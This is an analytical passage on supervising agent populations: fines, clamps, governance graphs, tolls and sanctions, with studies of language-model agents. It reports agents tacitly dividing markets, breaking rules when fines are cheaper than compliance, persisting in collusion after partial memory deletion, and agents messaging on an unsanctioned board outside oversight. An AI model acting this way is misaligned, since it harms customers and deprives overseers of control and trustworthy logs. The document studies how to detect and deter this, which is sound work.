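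The welfare results contain less information than they seem to. In the standard setting, average welfare with $N$ agents follows the formula

$$\frac{130}{N} - 0.2 \times \text{violation rate}.$$

The first term is constant because the agents always use up all 100 units and receive a 30% social bonus on top. Greedy requests only move units from one agent to another, and only the built-in fine of 0.2 changes the total. With 50 agents, welfare is 2.449 without supervision, 2.475 with the full system and 2.600 with the clamp. These differences come entirely from fines that agents avoided.

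The harm from greedy requests should show up as unequal sharing of the resource among agents. Alqithami measures this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount. With 50 agents, the index was 0.141 without supervision and 0.156 with the full system. With 100 agents, it rose from 0.159 to 0.167. The full system reduced violations but made the allocation slightly less equal, perhaps because it restrained some greedy agents and left others free to take more. The clamp, which restrained everyone, lowered the index to 0.103 with 50 agents and 0.093 with 100.

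Earlier versions reported much larger effects. In one, Alqithami reported that the violation rate fell from 0.48 to 0.07 and welfare rose by 12–18%. The conference version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), reports that the system prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of configurations, but its results table compares only different settings of the supervised system. The later simulations are a better guide because they compare supervised with unsupervised agents and test the system's parts separately.

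### When a fixed clamp is not enough

In this game, a supervisor should clamp the requests, which eliminates violations without a ledger, detector or attribution. The clamp is also a counterexample to Alqithami's claim that no supervisor with a limited budget can stop agents from capturing the system if their gains exceed that budget, because a clamp doesn't have to outbid the agents.

Clamping works so well here because the norm is a limit on one agent's action, the designers know the limit in advance, and the supervisor can block any request that exceeds it. It also doesn't reduce performance, since the agents use up the pool anyway, but it would if demand were uneven. If one agent urgently needed 90 units and the others needed only 10 between them, a clamp at 60 would leave 30 units unused.

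Other norms cannot be written as a limit on each agent. Two sellers might keep prices high by following each other, even though each charges a price that would be acceptable from a seller acting alone. Banning that price would also stop honest sellers from charging it, and the colluding pair could coordinate on another. The supervisor would have to detect the connection between the sellers' choices, and the framework's detector and link throttling are meant for this kind of problem. Inequality and overload are difficult for the same reason when they result from many individually reasonable requests.

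A supervisor may also lack the power to clamp. If it can fine agents but cannot block their actions or modify their programs, it has only the part of the framework that made no difference in the ablation. If it can see who committed each violation, it would then do better to fine the agent directly and immediately, by more than the violation is worth to that agent.

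## Supervising populations of language-model agents

The agents in Alqithami's simulation learned from rewards, which adjusted the numbers in their policies. An agent built on a language model usually has fixed weights while it works and adapts through its context, the text it receives before each decision. This text can include instructions, a record of earlier rounds, notices and the agent's own notes. A supervisor can therefore change the agent's next action by adding a sentence to the context, but a fine that never appears there cannot affect that action, however large. A penalty can affect the agent only by appearing in its context, changing the objective of its later training, or changing its access to tools and other agents.

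### How language models respond to penalties

An agent told about a fine may treat it as a price for breaking the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation in the prompt required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt mentioned only the rule, ten models always complied. When it also mentioned a fine of $2,400 and an unlikely audit, compliance fell in seven models, most sharply in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 34%. The fine was no larger than the saving and the company would probably never pay it, so breaking the rule was cheaper. The result therefore shows a risk of weak enforcement and doesn't show that fines in general reduce compliance.

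Explaining a penalty can strengthen it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's code. A rule required each agent to see the other's complete log before accepting its work, but the logs were too long to send. Agents earned 10 points for every correct verdict, so they had a reason to accept anyway. Cahyono waited until both agents had done so twice, then continued each conversation under several different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting:

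| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and agents read a notice about it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

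The unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any model, and the message had a large effect only on GPT-6-Luna. But the penalty was small. When the work was sound, the penalty only cancelled the 10 points for accepting it.

Findings about people may not hold for language-model agents. In experiments, people contribute much more to a common fund when they can pay to punish those who contribute little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no such increase among language models of any size tested.

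### A market that two firms can divide

The most detailed test of a supervisor for language-model agents is a simulated market in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026). It uses a version of the Cournot game in which two firms each decide how much to make of two products. Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models in this game often divide the market, each specialising in one product, even though they aren't told to and can't communicate.

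With the numbers from that earlier study, the price of a product is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total amount the firms make of it. Suppose firm 1 makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, while firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each can make up to 100 units per round. At equilibrium, each firm makes both products but more of the one that costs it less. If each makes only that product, both earn about 25% more and customers pay higher prices. Either firm could then earn an extra 200 in a single round by making 20 units of the other's product, so the firms will keep to this division of products only if they consider later rounds.

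Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues grade collusion from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe). The grade depends on how far two measures exceed their equilibrium values. One is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. The other is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product.

| Pattern | Firm 1's output of A and B | Price of each product | Profit per firm | Tier |
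|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| Divided market | 60 and 0 | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
| Cartel that shares both products | 30 and 30 | 70 | 1,500 | 0 |

The tier measures only market division, so it can miss other forms of collusion. In the last row, two firms restrict output but each supply half of each product. They get the lowest tier, even though they charge customers as much as firms that divide the market.

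### The governance graph

The supervisor's rules are in a public file that does not change during a run. Its core, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call a governance graph, lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the consequences of each move. A firm starts as active and can move to warning, fined and suspended, an escalation similar to Alqithami's. The graph also contains the routes back.

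Two programs apply the file. The Oracle looks for evidence of collusion in public market data, without using a language model. It checks whether

- firms change their output in the same direction at the same time,
- their quantities stay unusually similar for several rounds,
- one firm dominates a product, or
- a firm specialises heavily.

When a measure crosses its threshold, the Oracle opens a case and requests the move specified by the rules in the public file. The Controller checks that the graph permits this move, carries it out and records it in a log that nobody can edit. Neither program rewrites a firm's decision, although a suspended firm cannot produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

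Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can return to good standing by keeping the market competitive, and it earns a credit after two competitive rounds. Using a credit lowers its fine by one level. A firm can hold up to three credits, which lapse after ten rounds. It gets no relief while the Herfindahl index is above 0.65. One firm can supply up to 77% of a product without exceeding that threshold, compared with 64% at equilibrium.

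Before each decision, a firm also reads a notice with its own status, the other firm's status, the penalties so far and advice on how to recover, including "Diversify across commodities".

### Results over 90 runs

The experiment compared this system with no governance and with a written prohibition, a fixed text in each firm's prompt that banned collusion and market division but was not backed by penalties. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 times under each regime, giving 90 runs per regime.

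| Average or share of runs | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tiers 3 and 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average tier for all six pairs. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, lowering the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

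The supervisor issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none of these. It turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not coordinated for long enough.

### Fines or notices?

Firms under the governance graph faced fines and also read individual notices in every round. No regime used only one of these, so the results cannot show how much each contributed.

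The fines were large enough to deter collusion if they were likely enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the usual condition for deterrence, $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the probability of a sanction, $S$ its size and $\Delta\pi$ the gain from colluding. In the example above, the gain is 356 per round and the lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so collusion is unprofitable once the chance of a fine in each round exceeds about 56%.

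A fine of 75% of a firm's profit does not change which output earns the most. A firm already paying the fine therefore has a reason to change only if it knows that different behaviour will end the penalty or prevent the next one. It could perhaps infer this from many rounds of experience, but the notice listed the steps to take.

The notices also continued when no money was being deducted. In round 25, for example, the firm read that its status was "penalised" at a rate of 100% of profits, although the last deduction was in round 11. The advice to diversify was close to an instruction to lower the tier, since a firm that spreads its output evenly scores well on specialisation whatever prices it charges.

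The notices therefore probably caused much of the effect. Cahyono's comparison supports this, at least for GPT-6-Luna. The fines aren't necessarily redundant, because firms might learn to ignore notices that aren't backed by fines, as they apparently ignored the written prohibition. The prohibition was also a weak baseline. It was a single fixed text that never mentioned a firm's own conduct, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues selected the governance graph's settings in pilot runs, partly for how well they reduced severe market division.

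The experiment is good evidence that rules combined with feedback and consequences can stop these models from dividing a market between two firms. It is weaker evidence about markets with more firms, private messages or hidden sales. The Oracle observed every quantity, and the firms could not leave or return under another name. The models also did not train against the Oracle, so the experiment does not show whether they would eventually learn to stay just below its thresholds.

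### When a team benefits from a leader

A supervisor can also direct how agents discuss a problem. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, studied teams of three language-model agents that answered questions together. The agents first answered independently. A controller then chose from five actions:

- **explore**, which sends an agent down a different line of reasoning;
- **revise**, which makes it reconsider its answer;
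- **accept**, which approves an answer;
- **justify**, which asks for reasons or evidence; and
- **synthesize**, which combines the accepted answers.

Kwak based three controllers on theories of human leadership. The transactional leader checks answers against a standard and has agents revise those that fail. The transformational leader announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different approach. The situational leader reopens the discussion when the agents disagree, or when they agree on an answer but give conflicting reasons.

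Kwak tested the leaders with three models on four sets of questions. Only two of the 36 results were clearly better than a simple vote on the first answers. Both came from the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, on questions about social norms. The situational leader raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the transformational leader by 5.7. Only the situational leader also clearly beat a discussion without a leader, by 8 points.

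The reason is that reopening a discussion can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. The gain over a vote is

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \times \text{recovery} - P(\text{majority right}) \times \text{breakage},$$

where recovery is the share of wrong majorities that the team corrects and breakage is the share of right ones that it abandons. In the successful case, the first majority was wrong on 57% of questions. The situational leader's team corrected 28% of these and abandoned 18% of the right answers. Per 100 questions, it therefore gained about 16 right answers and lost about 8. Across all models and question sets, the same leader had a recovery rate of 14% and a breakage rate of 4.1%, so it did harm on average unless the majority was wrong at least 23% of the time.

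A leader helps when the team's first answers are often wrong, the team is able to correct them, and it would not do so by itself. On contested moral judgments, teams could hardly correct their errors with or without a leader. On hard mathematics problems they corrected many, but they did better without a leader. Teams of Gemma agents corrected 76% of wrong majorities without a leader, compared with 39% under the situational leader. Kwak found all three conditions in one of 24 settings, so the evidence for when a leader is unnecessary is much stronger than the evidence for when one helps.

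The timing of the actions mattered. A controller that chose the same kinds of action at random repaired 0.9% of wrong majorities, compared with 13.3% for the situational leader in the same test. A language model that coordinated the team with free-form messages reduced Gemma's accuracy on all four sets of questions, by 5.7 to 8.3 points. All these agents were trying to answer correctly, so the study does not cover agents that gain by misleading the team.

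### Sanctions on rewards, capabilities and participation

For agents that do have conflicting interests, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts the measures that authorities use against human cartels.

| What the sanction changes | Human equivalent | Examples for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Fines | Negative rewards in training, a lower trust score, rejected outputs |
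| Capabilities | Operating restrictions | No private messages, no shared memory, fewer tools |
| Participation | Debarment | Fewer trading partners, temporary removal, a permanent ban |

The evidence for reward penalties comes mainly from simpler learners. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning platforms set prices and paid a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Two platforms charging the same high price would both avoid this penalty, so it probably worked by discouraging each platform from raising its price first.

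Capability sanctions do not depend on how an agent interprets a fine. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town where agents running on xAI's Grok could steal, assault one another and set fire to buildings. A program that blocked such actions before they took effect stopped all 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs. When agents were instead sanctioned after a proven crime, they typically committed another within an hour of simulated time. One agent, whose instructions encouraged it to offend, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in that study, so other agents might be easier to deter.

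Removing memory is another capability sanction, and partial removal often fails to stop collusion. Deleting both agents' past messages ended collusion between Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents but left the collusion rate between the DeepSeek agents at 100%. At least some collusion continued in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted material.

Participation sanctions can fail if the supervisor removes only one member of a group. When Cahyono replaced one colluder with a fresh agent and the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in all 15 runs with DeepSeek, 13 of 15 with Gemini and 15 of 30 with GPT-6-Luna. The most reliable remedy was to remove the reason for breaking the rule by letting the agents send complete logs. Former colluders then read the logs and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

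Idowu and colleagues also consider leniency, which competition authorities use to turn cartel members against each other. In 2016, the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed a cartel to the European Commission. They describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) for pricing agents, which guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. Like the promise to the lone stag hunter, the guarantee costs nothing if it works. But if it is too generous, agents could take turns colluding and defecting to collect it.

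### Attribution, identity and useful cooperation

A supervisor first has to decide whom to sanction. Market data may show that collusion has occurred without showing who caused it. Agents built on the same model may also behave alike because they share training data, even if they are not responding to each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions without clear attribution could punish companies for behaviour they did not program.

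The supervisor then needs to recognise the same agent later. An owner can escape a ban or a bad reputation by copying an agent, changing it slightly or restarting it, all with almost no effort. A model's name is a poor way to identify an agent. In Cahyono's experiment, a fresh copy of the same model under the same name initially followed the rule, while an agent that kept its memory continued to break it with a new partner. The supervisor should therefore track an agent's memory as well as its model when attributing behaviour. To collect fines, it also needs an owner that cannot disappear along with the agent.

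The third obstacle is that collusion is hard to tell from useful cooperation. In the Cournot market, some specialisation is efficient because each firm makes one product more cheaply. The harm comes from restricting output. Similar quantities don't prove collusion either. If both firms had the same costs, they would produce equal amounts at the competitive equilibrium, which could set off the Oracle's check for quantities that stay too similar. Idowu and colleagues suggest comparing agents with a baseline for competitive behaviour in each domain. The Cournot game's equilibrium can serve as this baseline, but in a new kind of market nobody may know what honest competition looks like.

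### Who could supervise deployed agents

Several organisations already have some of the necessary powers, and each would need different information to use them.

| Supervisor | Identity | Logging | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The customer and model version behind each session | Prompts, outputs and tool calls of its own models | Retraining, limits on tools, closing accounts |
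| Platform operator | A lasting account for each agent, linked to its owner | Every message and action on the platform | Refusing actions, fines from deposits, exclusion |
| Regulator | The company legally responsible for each agent | The right to obtain records from developers and platforms | Fines on companies, orders to change a market's design |

A developer can change the model, but it sees only its own side of its agents' dealings with a competitor's agents. This limited view is a serious gap, because pairs of different models divided the Cournot market as readily as pairs of identical ones. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst cases.

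A platform operator is better placed because it can see both sides and stop an action before it takes effect, but its own agents may be among those it supervises. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing the agents in their town among three organisations, one of which hosted the system. An honest host prevented all crime, but a cheating host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared, signed record, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no means of attacking it. The method also works only for rules that a program can check, such as who may use a tool and how often, so it cannot detect whether a permitted message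 is misleading.

Logs are also incomplete if agents find a channel the supervisor does not know about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Agents could police one another, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out that punishing others leaves the punisher worse off, so each agent may prefer to leave it to the rest. Giving some agents formal authority is also risky. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), which places language models in government roles, suggests that failures may depend less on the model than on how the institution distributes and oversees power. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that tunes agents for performance should not control the thresholds for detecting collusion, and that people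 should be able to suspend agents in an emergency.

A regulator can act on companies that would otherwise supervise themselves. Competition law offers precedents for both penalties and changes to a market's design. The European Commission fined the truck cartel 2.93 billion euros, and it made container shipping companies stop announcing non-binding plans for future prices. It is less clear how such law applies to agents that divide a market without an agreement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that algorithms make it harder to distinguish an agreement from merely parallel behaviour.

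Rules for AI cover part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements, including human oversight, according to risk. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary. Okamoto and colleagues argue that both were meant for systems whose outputs people review, not for agents that take long sequences of actions on their own. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues think public rules and permanent logs fit well with the AI Act's emphasis on traceability and documentation. To use such logs across platforms, a regulator would need a common format and a way to tell when accounts on different platforms belong to the same company.

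## How much control is worth its cost

The supervisor of a population of agents must decide both how to intervene and how strongly. On the Braess network, the supervisor can calculate the effect of every possible toll on the shortcut, from zero to an amount that nobody would pay.

### The toll response curve

Let $t$ be the toll in minutes and $x$ the number of drivers, out of 4,000, who use the shortcut. A trip over the shortcut takes $40 + x/100$ minutes, and a trip on an old route takes $65 + x/200$. Drivers switch until both cost the same, toll included:

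$$40 + \frac{x}{100} + t = 65 + \frac{x}{200}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 5000 - 200t.$$

This holds for tolls between 5 and 25. Below 5 all the drivers prefer the shortcut, and above 25 none of them do. The average trip is therefore

$$T(t) = \begin{cases} 80 & \text{if } t \le 5,\\[2pt] 64.69 + \dfrac{(22.5 - t)^2}{20} & \text{if } 5 \le t \le 25,\\[4pt] 65 & \text{if } t \ge 25. \end{cases}$$

| Toll | Drivers on the shortcut | Average trip | Average revenue per driver | Borne by each driver if the supervisor keeps the revenue |
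|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 64.69 | 2.81 | 67.5 |
| 25 or more | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

The curve has a threshold at a toll of 5, because the shortcut saves a driver 5 minutes even when everyone uses it. A supervisor that tried a toll of 3 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that tolls don't work.

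Beyond the threshold, the benefit of raising the toll is large at first and then shrinks. Raising the toll from 5 to 6 shortens the average trip by 1.7 minutes, while raising it from 21.5 to the optimum of 22.5 shortens the trip by only 0.05 minutes.

Raising the toll past the optimum loses only 0.31 minutes here, because the old routes are nearly as good when traffic splits evenly. But on the holiday with 2,000 drivers, everyone uses the shortcut at tolls up to 25 and nobody does from 35 upwards, so a toll of 35 adds 15 minutes to every trip, as the barrier does. A supervisor that is unsure about traffic should therefore keep the toll close to 22.5, which is best on working days and does no harm on the holiday.

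### Thresholds in other systems

Oesterle expects sudden jumps in general. Banning or penalising one action may leave the equilibrium as it was or change it completely.

Language-model agents can respond just as abruptly. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had 20 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly choose among 16 positions. The supervisor gave agents a control bonus for choosing position 0. A competing reward rose towards a peak at position 12, and agents earned a little extra for choosing positions near one another.

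In the three settings where the bonus exceeded the peak of the competing reward, all 20 agents were at position 0 in every measured round of all eight runs. When the bonus was much smaller than the peak, they gathered at or near position 12. Between these extremes, the outcome depended on chance. For example, with a bonus of 6 and a peak of 8.4, seven runs ended near position 12 and one near position 0.

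Qian suggests that interventions on such populations either switch them from one stable pattern to another or do nothing. This may be too general. All the agents had the same payoffs and could read them in the prompt, so they had little reason to choose differently from one another. If agents valued the bonus differently, some would switch before others and the population's response would be more gradual.

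Qian also reports, as an exploratory finding, that raising the bonus by 0.5 had no effect, while lowering the competing incentive by 0.5 moved every run to position 0. The second change was larger because the incentive is multiplied by 12 at position 12, so lowering it by 0.5 cut the peak from 8.4 to 2.4.

### Penalties when the resource can run out

A system can also have several thresholds, one for each thing the supervisor cares about. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) models a population that shares a resource such as a fishery. Agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and the higher-earning strategy spreads. Cooperation restores the resource and defection depletes it.

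In one version, the supervisor penalises defectors when the resource is scarce. The penalty applies in full when the resource is exhausted and fades to nothing as it recovers. In one of the examples, an agent facing an exhausted resource gains 1.5 by defecting against a cooperator and 0.5 by defecting against another defector. The resource recovers only while more than five in six agents cooperate. The model's formulas then give these long-run results:

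| Full penalty | Agents that cooperate | Resource, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 83% | 11% |
| 4 | 83% | 65% |

Cooperation starts to spread at a penalty of 0.5, but the resource starts to recover only at 1.33. A penalty of 1 outweighs the gain from defecting against a defector but not the gain from defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation therefore stops spreading at half the population, which is too little for the resource to recover. If the supervisor measured only cooperation, the penalty would appear to be working.

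Too high a penalty can also do damage. If the payoffs under abundance are slightly different, so that agents gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, any penalty above 3.5 makes the system unstable, and cooperation and the resource level swing ever closer to their extremes. A penalty of 4, which restores 65% of the resource in the table, would then be too high.

Cao and colleagues recommend penalising early, because a penalty that applies when the resource is abundant can sustain full cooperation and a full resource. But this works only from a good starting point, since the penalty fades as the resource declines. They compare this schedule only with one that withdraws the penalty as conditions improve, and that withdrawal causes the instability. In the same model, a penalty that stayed above 1.5 would always make cooperation the better choice, so both examples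 would end with full cooperation and a full resource from almost any starting point.

*Tripartite System Dynamics of Cooperation Ecological Resources and Adaptive Regulation* (Liu, Li and Hua, 2026) presents a related model in which a regulator tightens control when cooperation or the resource falls below a target and relaxes it afterwards. This can produce endless cycles of crackdown and rebound. It can also lead to full cooperation with almost no intervention because the agents take over enforcement, but only if they punish one another by more than the temptation to defect (0.8 against 0.5 in one example).

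### When stronger or wider control does worse

Oesterle sketches a curve of improvement against the degree of restriction. Improvement is zero when nothing is restricted. Under full restriction, each agent has only one permitted action, so a supervisor that knows the best combination can impose it. Improvement need not rise steadily between these ends. The curve is illustrative rather than measured, but the barrier on the Braess network gives one point on it, achieving 98% of the possible improvement by banning one of three routes.

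In a small simulation by Oesterle, drivers choose between two car parks with ten spaces each, one of them slightly closer to most destinations. When all the spaces in the closer car park are open, too many drivers head for it and congest the road that leads there. Welfare is highest when the supervisor closes four of those ten spaces, and closing all of them is harmful.

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a market in which a "circuit breaker" temporarily froze agents whose recent dealings looked too harmful. They measured toxicity, the average estimated chance that an accepted deal does harm:

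| Toxicity at which the supervisor freezes an agent | Toxicity of accepted deals | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (strictest) | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting did worst on both toxicity and welfare. The setting with the lowest toxicity had about a quarter less welfare than the most lenient one, so the choice between those two depends on how much harm the toxicity does.

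Their results for taxes are less informative. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly. But most agents followed fixed rules and could not respond to the tax by behaving better, so the simulation could show only the tax's harms. Their main finding, that strict governance cut welfare by 40% with no gain in safety, comes from comparing populations that also differed in their mix of agents and their payoffs.

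Intervening on more agents can also produce worse results. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of four to six language-model agents working on shared tasks. They ranked the agents by how much changing each one alone helped the team, then changed the top one, the top two and so on.

On programming problems, teams solved 68.25% of tasks when one agent had a different underlying model and 57.75% when four did. Improving two prompts worked as well as improving four. On planning tasks in Minecraft, improving three agents' prompts gave a success rate of 44.2%, compared with 41.5% for improving all of them, and used a quarter less text.

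Some of this pattern follows from the method. Because the researchers started with the most promising agents, later changes were bound to help less on average. Replacing more agents also meant relying more on a different and possibly weaker model. The planning result is better evidence that intervening on many agents can do harm, because each new prompt was meant to be an improvement. However, the difference is only 2.7 points.

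### Three rules for setting the balance

A supervisor that knows its response curve still needs a rule for choosing a point on it.

The supervisor adds a weighted penalty for control to the performance loss and minimises the sum. If each minute of toll counts as much as $w$ minutes of average travel time, the sum is $T(t) + wt$. The best toll above the threshold is $22.5 - 10w$, or 17.5 for $w = 0.5$.

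As $w$ rises, the chosen toll falls gradually to about 14 and then, because of the threshold, drops to zero at $w = 0.84$. No weight leads to a toll of 10, because it would bring too little improvement for that much control. Two supervisors with almost the same weights can therefore choose very different policies. As with the price of governance, the answer also depends on how the supervisor combines the two quantities.

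A supervisor can cap the performance loss it accepts and minimise harm within that cap. Alqithami's supervisor follows a rule of this kind. Suppose the shortcut passes a school, so every car on it does some harm, and the authority accepts an average trip up to 0.2 minutes longer than the best attainable. It then sets a toll of 24.5, which leaves 100 cars on the shortcut. If it accepted an extra 0.32 minutes, it would clear the shortcut completely.

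Oesterle proposes picking the smallest intervention among those that achieve the best result. On the Braess network, a supervisor following this rule would charge a toll of 22.5 on the shortcut rather than on each narrow link, which would produce the same traffic but charge everyone. Exact ties are rare, so the rule matters more if the supervisor also counts near-ties. If the supervisor accepts any average travel time of up to 65 minutes, it can lower the toll to 20.

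| Rule | Toll | Drivers on the shortcut | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with $w = 0.5$ | 17.5 | 1,500 | 65.94 |
| Fewest cars past the school, with a loss of at most 0.2 | 24.5 | 100 | 64.89 |
| Least intrusive, counting exact ties only | 22.5 | 500 | 64.69 |
| Least intrusive, counting any average up to 65 | 20 | 1,000 | 65.00 |

Average trip times differ by just over a minute, but the number of drivers on the shortcut differs by a factor of 15. The choice of rule therefore matters more to the school and to the drivers who want the shortcut than to the average commuter.

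### Losses that a single score hides

Average travel time is a measure of welfare. An intervention can improve it and still make something else worse.

**Fairness.** At tolls between 5 and 25, the trip over the shortcut is shorter than the others by exactly the toll, but the toll offsets this gap only if everyone values money equally. A supervisor can give some agents more weight than others, but this changes the outcome it aims for. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that, for two agents, changing the weights moves the target along the set of outcomes where neither agent can gain without the other losing, and also changes the unweighted total.

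An authority that wanted revenue would set the toll at 12.5, where it collects the most and the average trip takes 69.69 minutes. If it keeps the money, any toll below 10 leaves drivers worse off than no toll, and they are best off with a toll so high that nobody pays it, which is the same as closing the road. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves more generally that if tolls count as a cost and delays rise linearly with traffic, tolls can do no better for drivers than closing roads. In Oesterle's simulations on enlarged Braess networks, tolls shortened trips, but the benefit was much smaller once the payments counted as a cost.

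In experiments by Lu, Huang and colleagues, replacing the model behind one to three agents raised success on office tasks by 1.5 to 6.5 points, but it also increased the amount of text the models processed by 19% to 73%. Whether the gain justifies the extra computation depends on the value of a completed task, which the success rate doesn't measure.

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) simulates a language model that sends messages to a network of 80 agents to make them cooperate. When rules forbade misleading claims and appeals to fear, cooperation was about 10 percentage points lower than without rules. But the agents scored 0.118 higher on the study's autonomy index, and influence was spread more evenly between well-connected and isolated agents. A combined score was 14.9% higher with the rules than without them, though a simple message filter scored within about 1% of the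 rules. Someone who cared only about cooperation would prefer having no rules.

Two measures of good behaviour can conflict. Lu, Huang and colleagues tested a team of agents that gives medical advice and found that the agents that helped most with diagnosis were often not the ones that helped with ethical questions. Changing the model behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Removing agents rather than changing their models lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

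### The case for minimal intervention

A supervisor usually knows less about the agents' preferences than the agents do. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 drivers are in a hurry and value a minute at 40 cents, while the others value it at 20. If the supervisor admits 500 drivers to the shortcut at random, the average trip time is the shortest possible, but only about 63 of the drivers in a hurry get the shortcut. A toll of 6 euros produces the same traffic, but all 500 drivers in a hurry take the shortcut. The time saved is then worth about 2,000 euros more each morning, and the supervisor does not need to know who is in a hurry.

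This argument also concerns the form of control. The toll still influences every driver, but it lets the drivers, who have the relevant information, choose their own routes.

A supervisor also has less room for control when agents can leave. The two-agent study above maximises welfare subject to individual rationality, the requirement that taking part leaves no agent worse off. On the road network, a toll below 10 with no refund fails this test for every driver. Strict control can also force agents out directly. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's scenarios with many hostile agents, the market shut down part-way through, which made it safe from then on but prevented any further deals.

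Agents that are free to choose also keep searching for better options. If a barrier closes the shortcut, nobody discovers that it would be faster on the holiday. If there is a toll instead, a few drivers will occasionally try the shortcut, and the supervisor can learn from their trips whether conditions have changed. These experiments are less useful when the supervisor can run them in a good simulation, and they may be unacceptable when a single failure is dangerous.

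### When harm is severe or irreversible

These arguments assume that the supervisor can correct a mistake. Suppose heavy traffic might damage a bridge on the shortcut and so add 15 minutes to every trip. Each driver loses 0.31 minutes a day if the authority closes the shortcut instead of charging the best toll. If workers can repair the bridge overnight, closure is worthwhile only if it lowers the daily chance of damage by at least 2 percentage points. If the damage is permanent and the authority values each day at 99.9% of the day before, the loss counts about 1,000 times as much, and a reduction of 0.002 percentage points is enough.

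Irreversibility also changes how a supervisor should search for the right strength of control. It can find the best toll by starting low and raising it, because a bad toll only slows traffic for a few mornings. This approach is unsafe if weak control might cause permanent damage. In the model by Cao and colleagues, the resource regrows in proportion to what is left, so no penalty can bring it back once it is gone. A supervisor in this position should start with strong control and relax it in small steps, watching the resource as well as the agents' behaviour.

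Strong control can be limited to one kind of action. In Alqithami's resource game, the fixed clamp eliminated forbidden requests but left the agents free to request anything below the limit. A supervisor that can identify the dangerous action may therefore be able to ban it outright without restricting others.

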